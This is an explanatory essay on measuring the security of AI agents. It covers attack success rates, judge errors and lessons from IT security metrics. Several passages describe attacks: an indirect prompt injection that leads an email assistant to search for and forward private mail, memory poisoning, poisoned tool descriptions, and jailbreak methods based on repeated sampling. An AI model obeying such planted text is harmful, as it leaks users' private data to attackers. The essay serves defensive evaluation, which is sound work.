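# Security metrics for AI agents and what carries over from IT security

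## AI agents, the attacks on them and what a security metric is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent sends the message, edits the file or runs the program itself. As it works, it reads text that strangers have written, and an attacker who controls some of that text may be able to steer what the agent does. Security metrics for agents are the measurements that developers, buyers and regulators use to judge how likely this is, how much harm it would do and how quickly anyone could stop it.

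IT security has measured such things for decades. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to a US government call for evidence widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. The changes needed follow largely from how agents work.

### The agent loop

An agent system has two main parts. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes them as at least one generative model and the "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST.) Engineers also call the scaffolding a harness. The model only produces text, and the harness handles every interaction with the outside world.

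*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, describes an agent's work as a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating state. The harness assembles an input and passes it to the model. The model generates text, which may include a tool call (the name of a tool and the values to run it with). The harness runs the call and adds the result to the input, and the model generates again. The loop stops when the agent has reached the goal, used up its budget or refused to go on.

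Memory and permissions also shape what the loop can do. Many agents store notes at the end of one session and load them at the start of another, so text from last week can influence an action today. The user or employer grants the agent access to a mailbox, a folder or a payment account, and the agent then acts with that access on every pass through the loop.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's unread messages. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the list of tools into one input. The model produces a call to the mail-reading tool, and the harness adds the text of the messages to the input. One message, from an unknown sender, contains a hidden instruction to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. This case comes from *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*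 (2026), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. On its next pass, the model may carry on with the summary, or it may produce a search for the sensitive messages and then a call to the sending tool. The attack involves no stolen password or crashed program, and the harness will run both calls because the user gave the assistant permission to search and send.

The planted text is an *indirect prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in data the agent reads. If the agent carries out the attacker's task, the result is *agent hijacking*.

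### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The weakness resembles an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison misleads security staff because a language model has no separate place to put the data. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can manipulate it into using its privileges and that no patch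 will fully fix this.

Developers try to mark the difference by labelling each stretch of text with its role, such as system, user or tool, and training the model to obey user text and treat tool text only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because only the label varied, the probes could learn only the label's effect on those activations. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. Across four models, the probes still classified 76–88% of this text as user text. They would have classified almost none of it that way if the labels determined how the model represents text internally. The models largely represent text that sounds like a user as user text, even when it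 is labelled as tool output.

The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks on agents succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered as least user-like and 70% when it registered as most user-like. Ye and colleagues probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether the largest models represent roles more distinctly.

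Models do not obey everything they read. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, a standard injection succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model except a small open one, where it succeeded in 26%. A less familiar kind of injection succeeded in 56–70% of attempts on all the models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models having learned to recognise known attacks but not who is speaking. They treat this as a fault that better training or design might fix, whereas David C suspects that nobody will ever fully fix it.

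The disagreement matters less for measurement than it seems, because both accounts describe today's systems in the same way. A reviewer can read a website's source code and confirm that every database query is parameterised, but no inspection of a model can yet show that it will ignore every planted instruction. Testers therefore attack the model and measure how often the attacks succeed.

### Who attacks, and through what

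The most useful way to classify attacks on agents is by who carries them out. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) distinguishes attackers who can query a system from attackers who can alter the documents and web pages it reads.

In a *direct prompt injection*, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. The aim may be to extract the system prompt or to misuse the agent's tools. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is also the user, who tries to make the model comply with a request it should refuse. The two terms overlap and papers define them differently, which is one reason to read the definitions before comparing two results. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker is a third party who may never have used the agent, such as someone who wrote an email, a web page or a shared file, and the user is usually the victim. Banning abusive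 accounts therefore gives some protection against jailbreaks but hardly any against hostile web pages.

In a memory poisoning attack, the attacker plants a false note or a hidden instruction in the agent's stored memory, and it takes effect in a later session. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains that this is hard to detect because the planting looks like an ordinary write to memory, the harm begins with an ordinary read, and no single session holds evidence of both. The attacker can be an outsider whose document the agent retrieves, or someone who can only send queries. One query-only attack in the survey planted its entries 98.2% of the time. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in the survey, which covers 116 papers up to April 2026, tests for harm across sessions.

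A tool's supplier is another possible attacker. An agent learns what a tool does from a written description, which enters the same input as everything else. Whoever publishes the tool, or breaks into the publisher's systems, can hide instructions in the description. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and feed injected text to the model.

Finally, the harness and the tools have the same kinds of flaws as other software. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution (an outsider running programs on the victim's machine) across 11 agent frameworks. Anyone who can reach such a flaw can exploit it, sometimes through the model, as when planted text leads the model to pass a malicious value to a badly written tool, which then acts on it. Conventional security testing applies to these flaws almost unchanged. CAISI set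 them aside in its call for evidence to concentrate on risks that come from the model. It included the risk that a model pursues the wrong objective unprompted, which an attack success rate can't measure because there is no attacker.

### Threat models, vulnerabilities and incidents

A *threat model* is a statement of who attacks, what they control and know, how often they may try and what counts as success. Chu similarly describes the adversary by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. A threat model for the email assistant might describe an outsider who controls the text of incoming mail, knows neither the model's weights nor its system prompt, wants to obtain private messages and can write as often as the spam filter allows. A small change to the threat model can make a defense useless. A rule that the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders stops this outsider but not an attacker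 who has taken over a colleague's account.

NIST's *vulnerability* glossary entry, which collects definitions from many standards, most often defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its procedures, controls or implementation that a threat source could exploit. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* page, from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines it more broadly as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The broader definition suits agents better. The email assistant's vulnerability is the combination of a model that may follow planted text and permission to send mail to anyone, with no faulty line of code. An *exploit* is the means of using a vulnerability, in this case the planted message.

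An *incident* is what follows in a live system, though the term is loosely defined. One definition in NIST's *security incident* entry covers events that "actually or potentially" jeopardise a system or its information, while another requires actual or imminent jeopardy. A planted email that the assistant read and ignored arguably counts under the first definition but not the second. Two companies with identical agents and mail could therefore report very different numbers of incidents.

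### Two meanings of red teaming

In red teaming, testers deliberately attack a system to find failures or estimate how often they occur. The term covers rather different activities in IT security and in AI. For IT security, NIST's *red team* entry defines a red team as an authorised group that emulates an adversary's attack on an enterprise's security, partly to show what works for the defenders. Such a team may send phishing emails, try the building's doors and note whether anyone raises the alarm. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to Prussian war games and argue that work on generative AI has narrowed it to a hunt for flaws in the model. An AI red team often spends its time writing prompts and examining the answers.

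*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reviews 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them reported agreeing the scope beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software. Commercial red teams rarely publish their reports, so the gap between the two fields may be smaller in practice. Still, the gap means that "the agent passed red teaming" can refer to two different findings. For the email assistant, a team that probes the model learns how often it follows a planted instruction. A team that tests the organisation also learns whether the mail server would have blocked the forwarded messages and whether anyone would have noticed them leaving.

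### What a security metric describes

A security metric may describe any of four things.

*Exposure* is what an attacker can reach, and what an agent can reach on the attacker's behalf. An analyst can often determine it from the configuration, without running an attack. A common checklist, which the Frontier Model Forum repeats, tests whether an agent combines access to private data, contact with untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three.

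*Resistance* is how often attacks fail. *Impact* is how much harm a successful attack does. IT security often expresses impact as a severity score, an expert's rating of how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows why resistance and impact need separate figures. Its staff tested five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but this average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom. Running a malicious script often succeeded and had grave consequences, while large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would still be a disaster for the user.

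*Response* is how fast the defenders stop the harm. Dehghantanha proposes time to contain as one measure for agents, counted from the start of an incident until it can do no further harm. For the email assistant, that might be the time until someone revokes its access to the mailbox, although this will not bring back messages it has already sent.

These properties can change independently. If the employer limits outgoing mail to approved recipients, exposure and likely impact fall, but the model remains as easy to fool as before. The developer can improve resistance by retraining the model to ignore more injections, but a successful attack would still do as much damage.

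Most published figures for agents concern resistance, and the usual one is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by a stated total. Testers also measure *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack present. AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI used, supports both measurements because each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. If the agent completes the attacker's task in 30 of 200 scenarios and the user's task in 150, the ASR is 15% and utility under attack is 75%. Whether 15% is a fair measure of the danger depends on which attacks were included and who chose them. Some scenarios may count towards both figures, since an agent can deliver the summary and forward the private mail in the same run. A user who sees only the summary would have no reason to suspect anything. An assistant that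 refused to open any email would have an ASR of zero, but also a utility of zero.

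## What conventional IT security learned about measuring itself

Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails and count how many people click. Like an attack success rate, the click rate can look good because the test was weak, since few people click on clumsy emails. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) warns that a badly designed phishing test can produce a better result while revealing less about how staff would handle a convincing email. The guide, SP 800-55, is NIST's current advice on choosing security measures, and most of it concerns more basic figures than click rates.

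### How a measurement programme works

Schroeder and colleagues reserve the word *measure* for numbers that keep their meaning outside the assessment that produced them. Anyone can interpret the finding that 98% of authorised accounts belong to current employees and 2% to people who have left. But when an assessor puts a company at "level 3" for access control, the 3 combines several qualities, and readers need the scale to interpret it. A red, amber or green risk rating is therefore an assessment, not a measurement. Most organisations use both assessments and measurements.

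A measurement programme starts from a list of the controls (countermeasures) the organisation already has. Staff then choose measures that are relevant to what they are trying to protect. For example, an accurate count of port scans (probes for open network connections) against a public website is little help if the aim is to keep the site available. For each measure, staff write down the formula, the target, the data source and how often someone will collect the data. Where possible, someone other than the data's owner collects it. Staff compare the results with the target and repeat the measurement in the same way each quarter or year, because a trend is usually more informative than a single value.

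The guide describes four types of measure. *Implementation* measures track whether a control is in place, such as the percentage of systems with up-to-date patches. *Effectiveness* measures track whether the control works. For example, a company might chart, over five years, the share of its incidents that began with badly configured access controls. *Efficiency* measures track speed, such as the average time staff take to respond to an incident. *Impact* measures track the consequences for the organisation, such as regulatory fines or the cost of dealing with incidents.

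Implementation is usually the easiest of these to measure, since a scanner can count patches. It is harder to work out what share of incidents came from bad access settings, because staff have to notice the incidents, investigate them and agree on the causes. But implementation figures can mislead, because a company can score 100% with a control that does nothing.

Two other frameworks cover similar topics. ISO/IEC 27004 is international guidance on evaluating the kind of security management system that ISO/IEC 27001 requires. The European standards body ETSI publishes a common set of operational indicators so that organisations can compare their incidents and weaknesses with one another's.

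These documents help an organisation collect numbers consistently, but they can't provide a measure of its overall security. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that perfect measurement is difficult because mathematical models differ from practice, and they advise organisations to experiment with relative metrics over time. Julisch (2009), at IBM Research, pointed to the lack of a basic unit of measurement. Some security metrics are percentages, and others are frequencies, counts or sums of money.

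### Annualised loss expectancy

Money is the obvious candidate for a common unit. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) proposed it for US federal computer centres, noting that courts already use money to compensate people for everything from physical damage to mental anguish. (The bureau later became NIST.) Its measure, now usually called *annualised loss expectancy* or ALE, is the product of two estimates:

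ALE = incidents per year × loss per incident

Students still learn from textbooks such as *Invitation to Cybersecurity* to use annualized loss expectancy (ALE) to decide whether a security control is worth buying. They calculate the ALE with and without the control, and reject the control if it costs more than the difference.

If a company's staff lose 40 laptops a year at a cost of $2,000 each, its annualized loss expectancy (ALE) is $80,000. A tracking service that costs $25,000 a year and halves the losses would save $40,000 a year, so it is worth buying. If next year's count is 34 or 46 instead, the service would save $34,000 or $46,000, which is still more than it costs.

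The same company has never had its customer database stolen. Staff guess that a theft would happen once in 20 years and cost $4 million. A monitoring system that costs $80,000 a year would halve the frequency. But the staff could as reasonably have guessed anything from once in 50 years to once in 5, and a loss of $500,000 to $20 million.

| Guess | Incidents per year | Loss per incident | ALE | Yearly saving from monitoring |
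|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | $500,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Middle | 0.05 | $4 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| High | 0.2 | $20 million | $4 million | $2 million |

The high ALE is 400 times the low one because the frequency estimates differ by a factor of 10 and the loss estimates by a factor of 40. The monitoring system wastes $75,000 a year if the low ALE is right and is well worth its price if the high one is. More careful arithmetic would not help the company decide, because the uncertainty is in the estimates.

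The National Bureau of Standards knew that its inputs were rough and thought estimates to the nearest power of ten good enough for most purposes. Its analysts chose a whole number *i* for impact and another, *f*, for frequency, so that the loss was 10^i dollars and the rate was 10^(f−3)/3 incidents a year. Multiplying the two gives

ALE = 10^(i+f−3) / 3

A one-step increase in both *i* and *f* therefore raises the ALE a hundredfold. One of the bureau's examples is a payment system in which insiders could redirect cheques to another address with little risk of detection. The bureau had no past cases to count, so it estimated the frequency of fraud from the number of people who knew of the weakness. It estimated one fraud every three years if one or two hundred people knew, and one every hundred days if the number was closer to a thousand. If each fraud cost $100,000, the ALE would be about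 $33,000 at the lower frequency and about $333,000 at the higher one.

Soo Hoo points out in *How Much Is Enough?* that even when both inputs are right, ALE can't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. A thousand thefts of $200 every year and one theft of $4 million every 20 years both have an ALE of $200,000, but only the large theft might put the company out of business.

The calculation does work in some industries, such as life insurance. Network World's *ALEatory ALE* (2006) gives the example of a customer who has a 0.5% chance of dying this year and holds a $1 million policy, which makes the expected loss $5,000. Insurers can estimate that 0.5% from long records of deaths, and they soon find out if it is wrong. Rich (2010), in *FireStarter*, a post for the security research firm Securosis, accepted ALE for lost laptops and shop theft but called it worthless for most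 of information security, because nobody can measure the value of information. The frequency of breaches is hardly easier to measure. Kabay (2009), in *Security metrics research*, complained that organisations miss some breaches, fail to report others and rely on badly designed surveys with tiny response rates.

### The sceptics

Researchers have built far more elaborate models than ALE, using techniques from economics, computer science and reliability theory. Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveys much of this work from 1981 to 2008, some 90 models and metrics by the count in *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026). Verendel classified the work by the aspect of security it covered, what it tried to quantify, what it assumed and how it had been validated. He found it "strikingly unclear" whether most of the methods held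 up in systems in actual use. Few researchers had compared their methods with empirical data, and many had borrowed assumptions from other fields without good evidence that these hold in security. Reliability engineers, for instance, often treat failures as independent accidents, but an attacker who finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly. By "weak hypothesis" Verendel meant that nobody had properly tested the idea, not that it was false.

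In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot asked whether security research follows the practices that other sciences take for granted. They compared a selection of security research with work on the philosophy of science. Because they chose their examples and did not count cases, their paper is good evidence that certain errors occur and persist, but it does not show how common those errors are.

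Their main argument rests on an asymmetry that *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) had already described. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because "secure" means that it will avoid future harm, and a system that has survived so far may still fail.

Nobody can refute a claim that some defense is necessary for security. If an expert says that a secure password must contain digits and special characters, a critic would have to produce a secure password without them, and there is no way to identify one. The expert could instead define a secure password as one that withstands 10^14 guesses. That is testable, but the expert would still have to assume that real attackers will stop at 10^14 guesses. Herley and van Oorschot argue that security staff therefore have many ways to justify adding a measure and no way to justify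 removing one, so users end up with more and more rules.

People who claim that a system is secure often don't specify which attackers, harms and time period they mean. In principle one break refutes the claim, but they can then say that the attack was outside it. Even a mathematical proof leaves room for this. Herley and van Oorschot describe how researchers attacked a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, that others had proved secure. The model behind the proof ignored differences in how real implementations report errors, and the attackers used those differences to extract small amounts of text. A claim about outcomes, such as "sites that adopt this rule will have fewer stolen accounts within a year", is much easier to prove wrong.

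Password rules went largely untested for three decades. In the late 1970s, Morris and Thompson recommended mixing letters, digits and special characters, assuming users would then choose random-looking strings. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which was sound advice but made it hard to see what users were choosing. Herley and van Oorschot report that when researchers finally obtained data, they found the rules had not had the predicted effect.

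### The case for measuring anyway

In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, Shostack replied to Verendel that "security" is too broad to test. He argued that nobody could represent a person's health correctly with numbers, but that many aspects of health can be usefully measured. He added that a measure can help people improve even if it is not correct. A reader of his post pointed out that Verendel had expressly declined to reject the idea of quantification and was criticising attempts to quantify security as a whole, which would mean that the two men disagree little.

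Herley, commenting on the same post, predicted that anyone who repeated the survey in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion. He seems to have been about right. *How to Quantify the Security Level of Embedded Systems?* (Longueira-Romero et al., 2021) cites findings that hardly any security indicator has solid theory or evidence behind it, and that many lack a stated scale, unit or reference value. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* still presents Verendel's verdict as current, but does not test it again.

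Other defenders argue that metrics are necessary. Schneier (2008), in *Does Risk Management Make Sense?*, observed that no business can avoid managing risk, so the only choice is between using data and reacting to hunches and anecdotes. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) agrees with Verendel's criticism but holds that people who make security decisions need acceptable metrics, even imperfect ones. This is a fair argument for having metrics, but it gives no reason to trust any particular one.

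Soo Hoo's more practical approach is to replace each single guess with a probability distribution, so that a manager can see how much uncertainty affects the answer and which missing fact would be most worth finding out. He also expected insurance claims to supply better data in time. When he ran his model on publicly available figures, it recommended only the cheapest additional safeguards. He called this conclusion very weak because many experts thought the figures understated computer crime.

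Even accurate figures might not lead to good security decisions. In *Some Problems in Quantified Security* (2010), Verendel cited behavioural economics experiments in which people given correct probabilities and losses did not always handle them rationally. He used theory and calculation to explore how this could affect two security decisions, but did not observe security staff, so the effect on real decisions remains a hypothesis.

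### What a penetration test can show

In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a system as an attacker would. If they succeed, they have shown that a flaw exists, even if they found it by luck, because the owner can repeat their steps. A failed attempt shows only that these testers did not find a way in with the tools and time they had.

*The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (2020) quotes a handbook by Stuttard and Pinto, experienced testers who warn that following every step of their method will not guarantee that readers find every vulnerability. The method does provide reasonable assurance that testers have probed the parts of the system that matter. The paper adds that such methods are useful because the systems under test tend to resemble one another, so testers can make assumptions about a new one. The methods are presumably less useful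 for unfamiliar kinds of system.

The number of findings is also a poor measure. A report that lists three flaws may describe a worse system than one that lists ten, if the team that found ten was better or had more time. A break-in alone also does not show how often attackers would try the same thing or what it would cost, which is why the National Bureau of Standards held that penetration attempts could not replace a risk analysis.

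Security tests are most useful for correcting claims about how secure a system is. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes revising such claims in response to counterexamples, an approach it draws from the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos. When testers break a system, its owner fixes it or admits that the claim was too broad. With ordinary software, testers can usually repeat the attack to confirm that the fix worked.

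### Four conditions for a useful metric

IT security metrics have worked where the thing being counted was stable, repeated measurements agreed, fixing a flaw removed it, and there was outcome data to check the numbers against.

Patching is a stable thing to measure, because a server either has a given patch or lacks it, and it will be the same server next month. Incident counts are less stable because organisations define incidents differently. Counts of known vulnerabilities are also less stable, since they rise when software gets worse but also when people search harder. Schroeder and colleagues list these counts, along with phishing results, among the figures that depend heavily on the work done to produce them.

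Schroeder and colleagues also ask that a measure not depend on who takes it and that it give consistent results under identical conditions. Repeat scans of the same servers will produce nearly the same patch figure, but two teams estimating how often cheque fraud occurs could easily differ by one step on the 1979 scale, which is a tenfold difference.

When a developer replaces a vulnerable database query with a parameterised one, the injection attack on that query stops working for every attacker, so a falling count of such unfixed flaws is real progress. Forced password changes did not reliably shut attackers out. Herley and van Oorschot cite an experiment in which researchers could easily guess many of the new passwords from the old ones, so a company could report full compliance and remain exposed.

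Finally, someone has to be able to check whether the number was right. A company learns each year how many laptops it lost. The EPSS system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a known software flaw in the next 30 days, and anyone with exploitation records can check its forecasts a month later. A company that expects to lose its customer database once in 20 years might wait decades to learn whether that was a good estimate, and by then the database and the attackers would have changed.

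## When an attack success rate is a valid measurement

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who attack language models often compare attack success rates (ASRs) that don't measure the same thing. A medical trial would make the same mistake if it reported that 65% of patients survived on a new drug and 40% on the old one, but counted survivors after two years for the new drug and after three years for the old one. Most of the paper's examples are jailbreaks of chat models, but the argument applies to any ASR, including those for agents.

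### What the rate is an estimate of

An ASR summarises one set of attacks on one occasion. People use it to draw conclusions about attacks that nobody has run, which makes it an estimate of an underlying probability. Statisticians call the quantity they want to estimate the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand for an ASR by the success criteria, the distribution of attack goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. This definition is equivalent to an IT security threat model with probabilities added.

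For the email assistant, the success criterion might be that a private message reaches an address the attacker controls. The goals might be to obtain passwords, contracts and medical letters, in the proportions attackers would seek them. The conditions might be that the attacker can send ten emails and does not know the system prompt. The tester also needs a rule for combining the ten results, such as counting a goal as reached if any email works.

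Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they are meant to measure, and if each ASR is a valid measurement of its own quantity. A larger sample will not help if either condition fails. Even scores from the same test may not be comparable. If a developer has trained a new model on the test's contents, its score no longer measures the same thing as the old model's score.

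Testers divide by different totals when they calculate an attack success rate (ASR). Dehghantanha found that studies of multi-agent systems use the term for different units and different events, and recommended names such as per-message ASR and per-run ASR. If an attacker sends ten messages in each of 20 runs, and exactly one message works in 12 of those runs and none in the other eight, the ASR is 60% per run and 6% per message.

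### One attempt against 392

In one example, Chouldechova and colleagues examine two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established method called GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. They ran the GCG search for 500 steps and then generated a single response to each request.

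Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and generated eight responses with each, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack counted as a success if the judge accepted it.

The 0.31 figure estimates how often one response succeeds, while 0.89 is roughly how often at least one of 392 does. If each response to a request had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. A fairer test would have also given GCG 392 attempts, using the strings it produced along the way.

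Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2, except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with randomness. More random output made success less likely on many requests, but it raised the chance on others from almost zero to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

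They also examined a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods that gave each method about 50 attempts per request but sent the plain request, the baseline, only once. When they sent each plain request 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, at a very random setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition alone seems to do about as well as most of these methods. These are old chat models, and the figures don't measure how well a current agent resists attack. However, comparing many attempts with a single attempt would be a flaw in testing any system whose output varies.

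### How success grows with more attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A published ASR can be used in this formula only if every goal is equally difficult. Otherwise, the result may not show what a persistent attacker could do. For example, two agents could each have an ASR of 10% on 100 goals, but every goal has p = 0.1 against agent A, while 20 goals have p = 0.5 against agent B and the other 80 are impossible.

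| Attempts per goal | Agent A: goals reached | Agent B: goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 50 | 99% | 20% |

The one-attempt rate does not distinguish the two agents. When goals differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average rate always overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts, because extra attempts add little on goals that the attacker has already reached or can hardly reach.

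Testers can correct the overestimate by estimating p for each goal, applying the formula to each one and averaging the results, but with a short test this method underestimates the attacker's success. A goal with a 1 in 500 chance of success per attempt will probably show no successes in 100 attempts, so the tester will estimate its chance at zero. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has an 86% chance of reaching that goal.

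Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured the size of this error. They ran three jailbreak methods against two models on 159 harmful requests, and used the first 100 attempts to predict success within 1,000. The goal-by-goal formula was wrong by 12 percentage points on average. They did better by assuming that the chances of success across goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When the number of attempts is large, this implies that

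share unreached after N attempts = share unreached after n attempts × (n/N)^α

When many goals are close to impossible, the parameter α is small and the unreached share shrinks slowly. If 40% of goals remain unreached after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will remain after 1,000. This method reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

A beta distribution can't account for goals that are truly impossible, so it predicts that an attacker who makes enough attempts will eventually reach every goal. That would be wrong for agent B. A tester who has seen 100 attempts at a goal fail can't tell whether success is impossible or just rare.

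The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts, so a comparison is only meaningful if it specifies that number. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that randomly altering letters in the request did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Attempts are also rarely independent, because real attackers learn from their failures and defenders may block them. Measuring success directly at several numbers of attempts is safer, and some red teams and developers now do this for agents.

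### Goals that do not match the claim

An attack goal belongs in a test only if reaching it would do the kind of harm the test is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 "harmful" requests behind the comparison of 17 jailbreaks and found many that no sensible policy would forbid, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. The original study reported success rates of over 0.80 in this category as a failure of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but much of what it recorded was the models answering acceptable questions.

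Comparisons between categories of harm have a similar problem. A model may fail more often on adult content than on crime because the test's requests about adult content were easier to get past it. The comparison would be sound if testers had drawn both sets from real users' requests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns against comparing different applications on a vague ASR for much the same reason, since a banking chatbot needs to be tested with attacks that concern banking.

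An agent test can also fail to deliver the attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a scenario that runs correctly from one that measures something. If the tester plants an instruction in a file that the agent has no reason to open, the run will finish without errors and the agent will appear to have resisted the attack.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

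To decide whether a jailbreak succeeded, someone has to judge whether the response is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to whichever judge they used.

In one test, eight judges scored the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable to attack than Llama 2, at 7.7% against 3.5%. Another rated it as less vulnerable, at 1.9% against 4.4%, although that gap could be chance. A human annotator found little difference between the two models. The first judge had flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator considered harmless. Of these, 32 were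 apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, and the judge had flagged them because of their topic. With only one annotator, the human labels may contain errors, but the judges' disagreement with each other does not depend on those labels.

A program can often check whether an attack on an agent succeeded, for example by testing whether an email left the outbox, but the program may be wrong. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier test, in which four small models used tools whose descriptions were either clean or poisoned with forwarding instructions. Their grading program was given the information about which descriptions were poisoned, and could record an attack success only for those. The same user-authorised use of two tools could therefore count as harmless in a clean run and as a hijack in a poisoned one. When they graded the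 runs again without this information, 58 supposed successes or hijack attempts turned out to be ordinary completed tasks. Three real leaks of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding remained.

Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple check that any tester could adopt. The tester keeps the agent's recorded behaviour the same, changes only the label that identifies the run as attacked, and sees whether the grade changes. The original program gave the same results every time, so rerunning it would never have revealed the fault.

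### How judge errors distort the rate

The effect of a judge's mistakes is easy to calculate. Let a be the true success rate. The judge correctly accepts some share of the real successes, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly accepts some share of the failures, its false positive rate (FPR). Real successes make up a fraction a of all cases and failures make up 1 − a, so on average

measured ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

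Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable, each with a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. For the first system its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, which gives

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

For the second system, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.30:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The second system looks considerably less secure only because the judge errs differently on it. Reporting that the judge is "80% accurate" would not reveal this. This can happen in practice. Claude 2.1, an older model, had an unusual way of responding safely that two different judges often mistook for compliance.

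False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks on an agent succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The measured success rate will be about 5.9%, and roughly five of every six reported successes will be false. If the developer halved the true success rate, the measured rate would fall only to about 5.4%, so the improvement would be hard to see.

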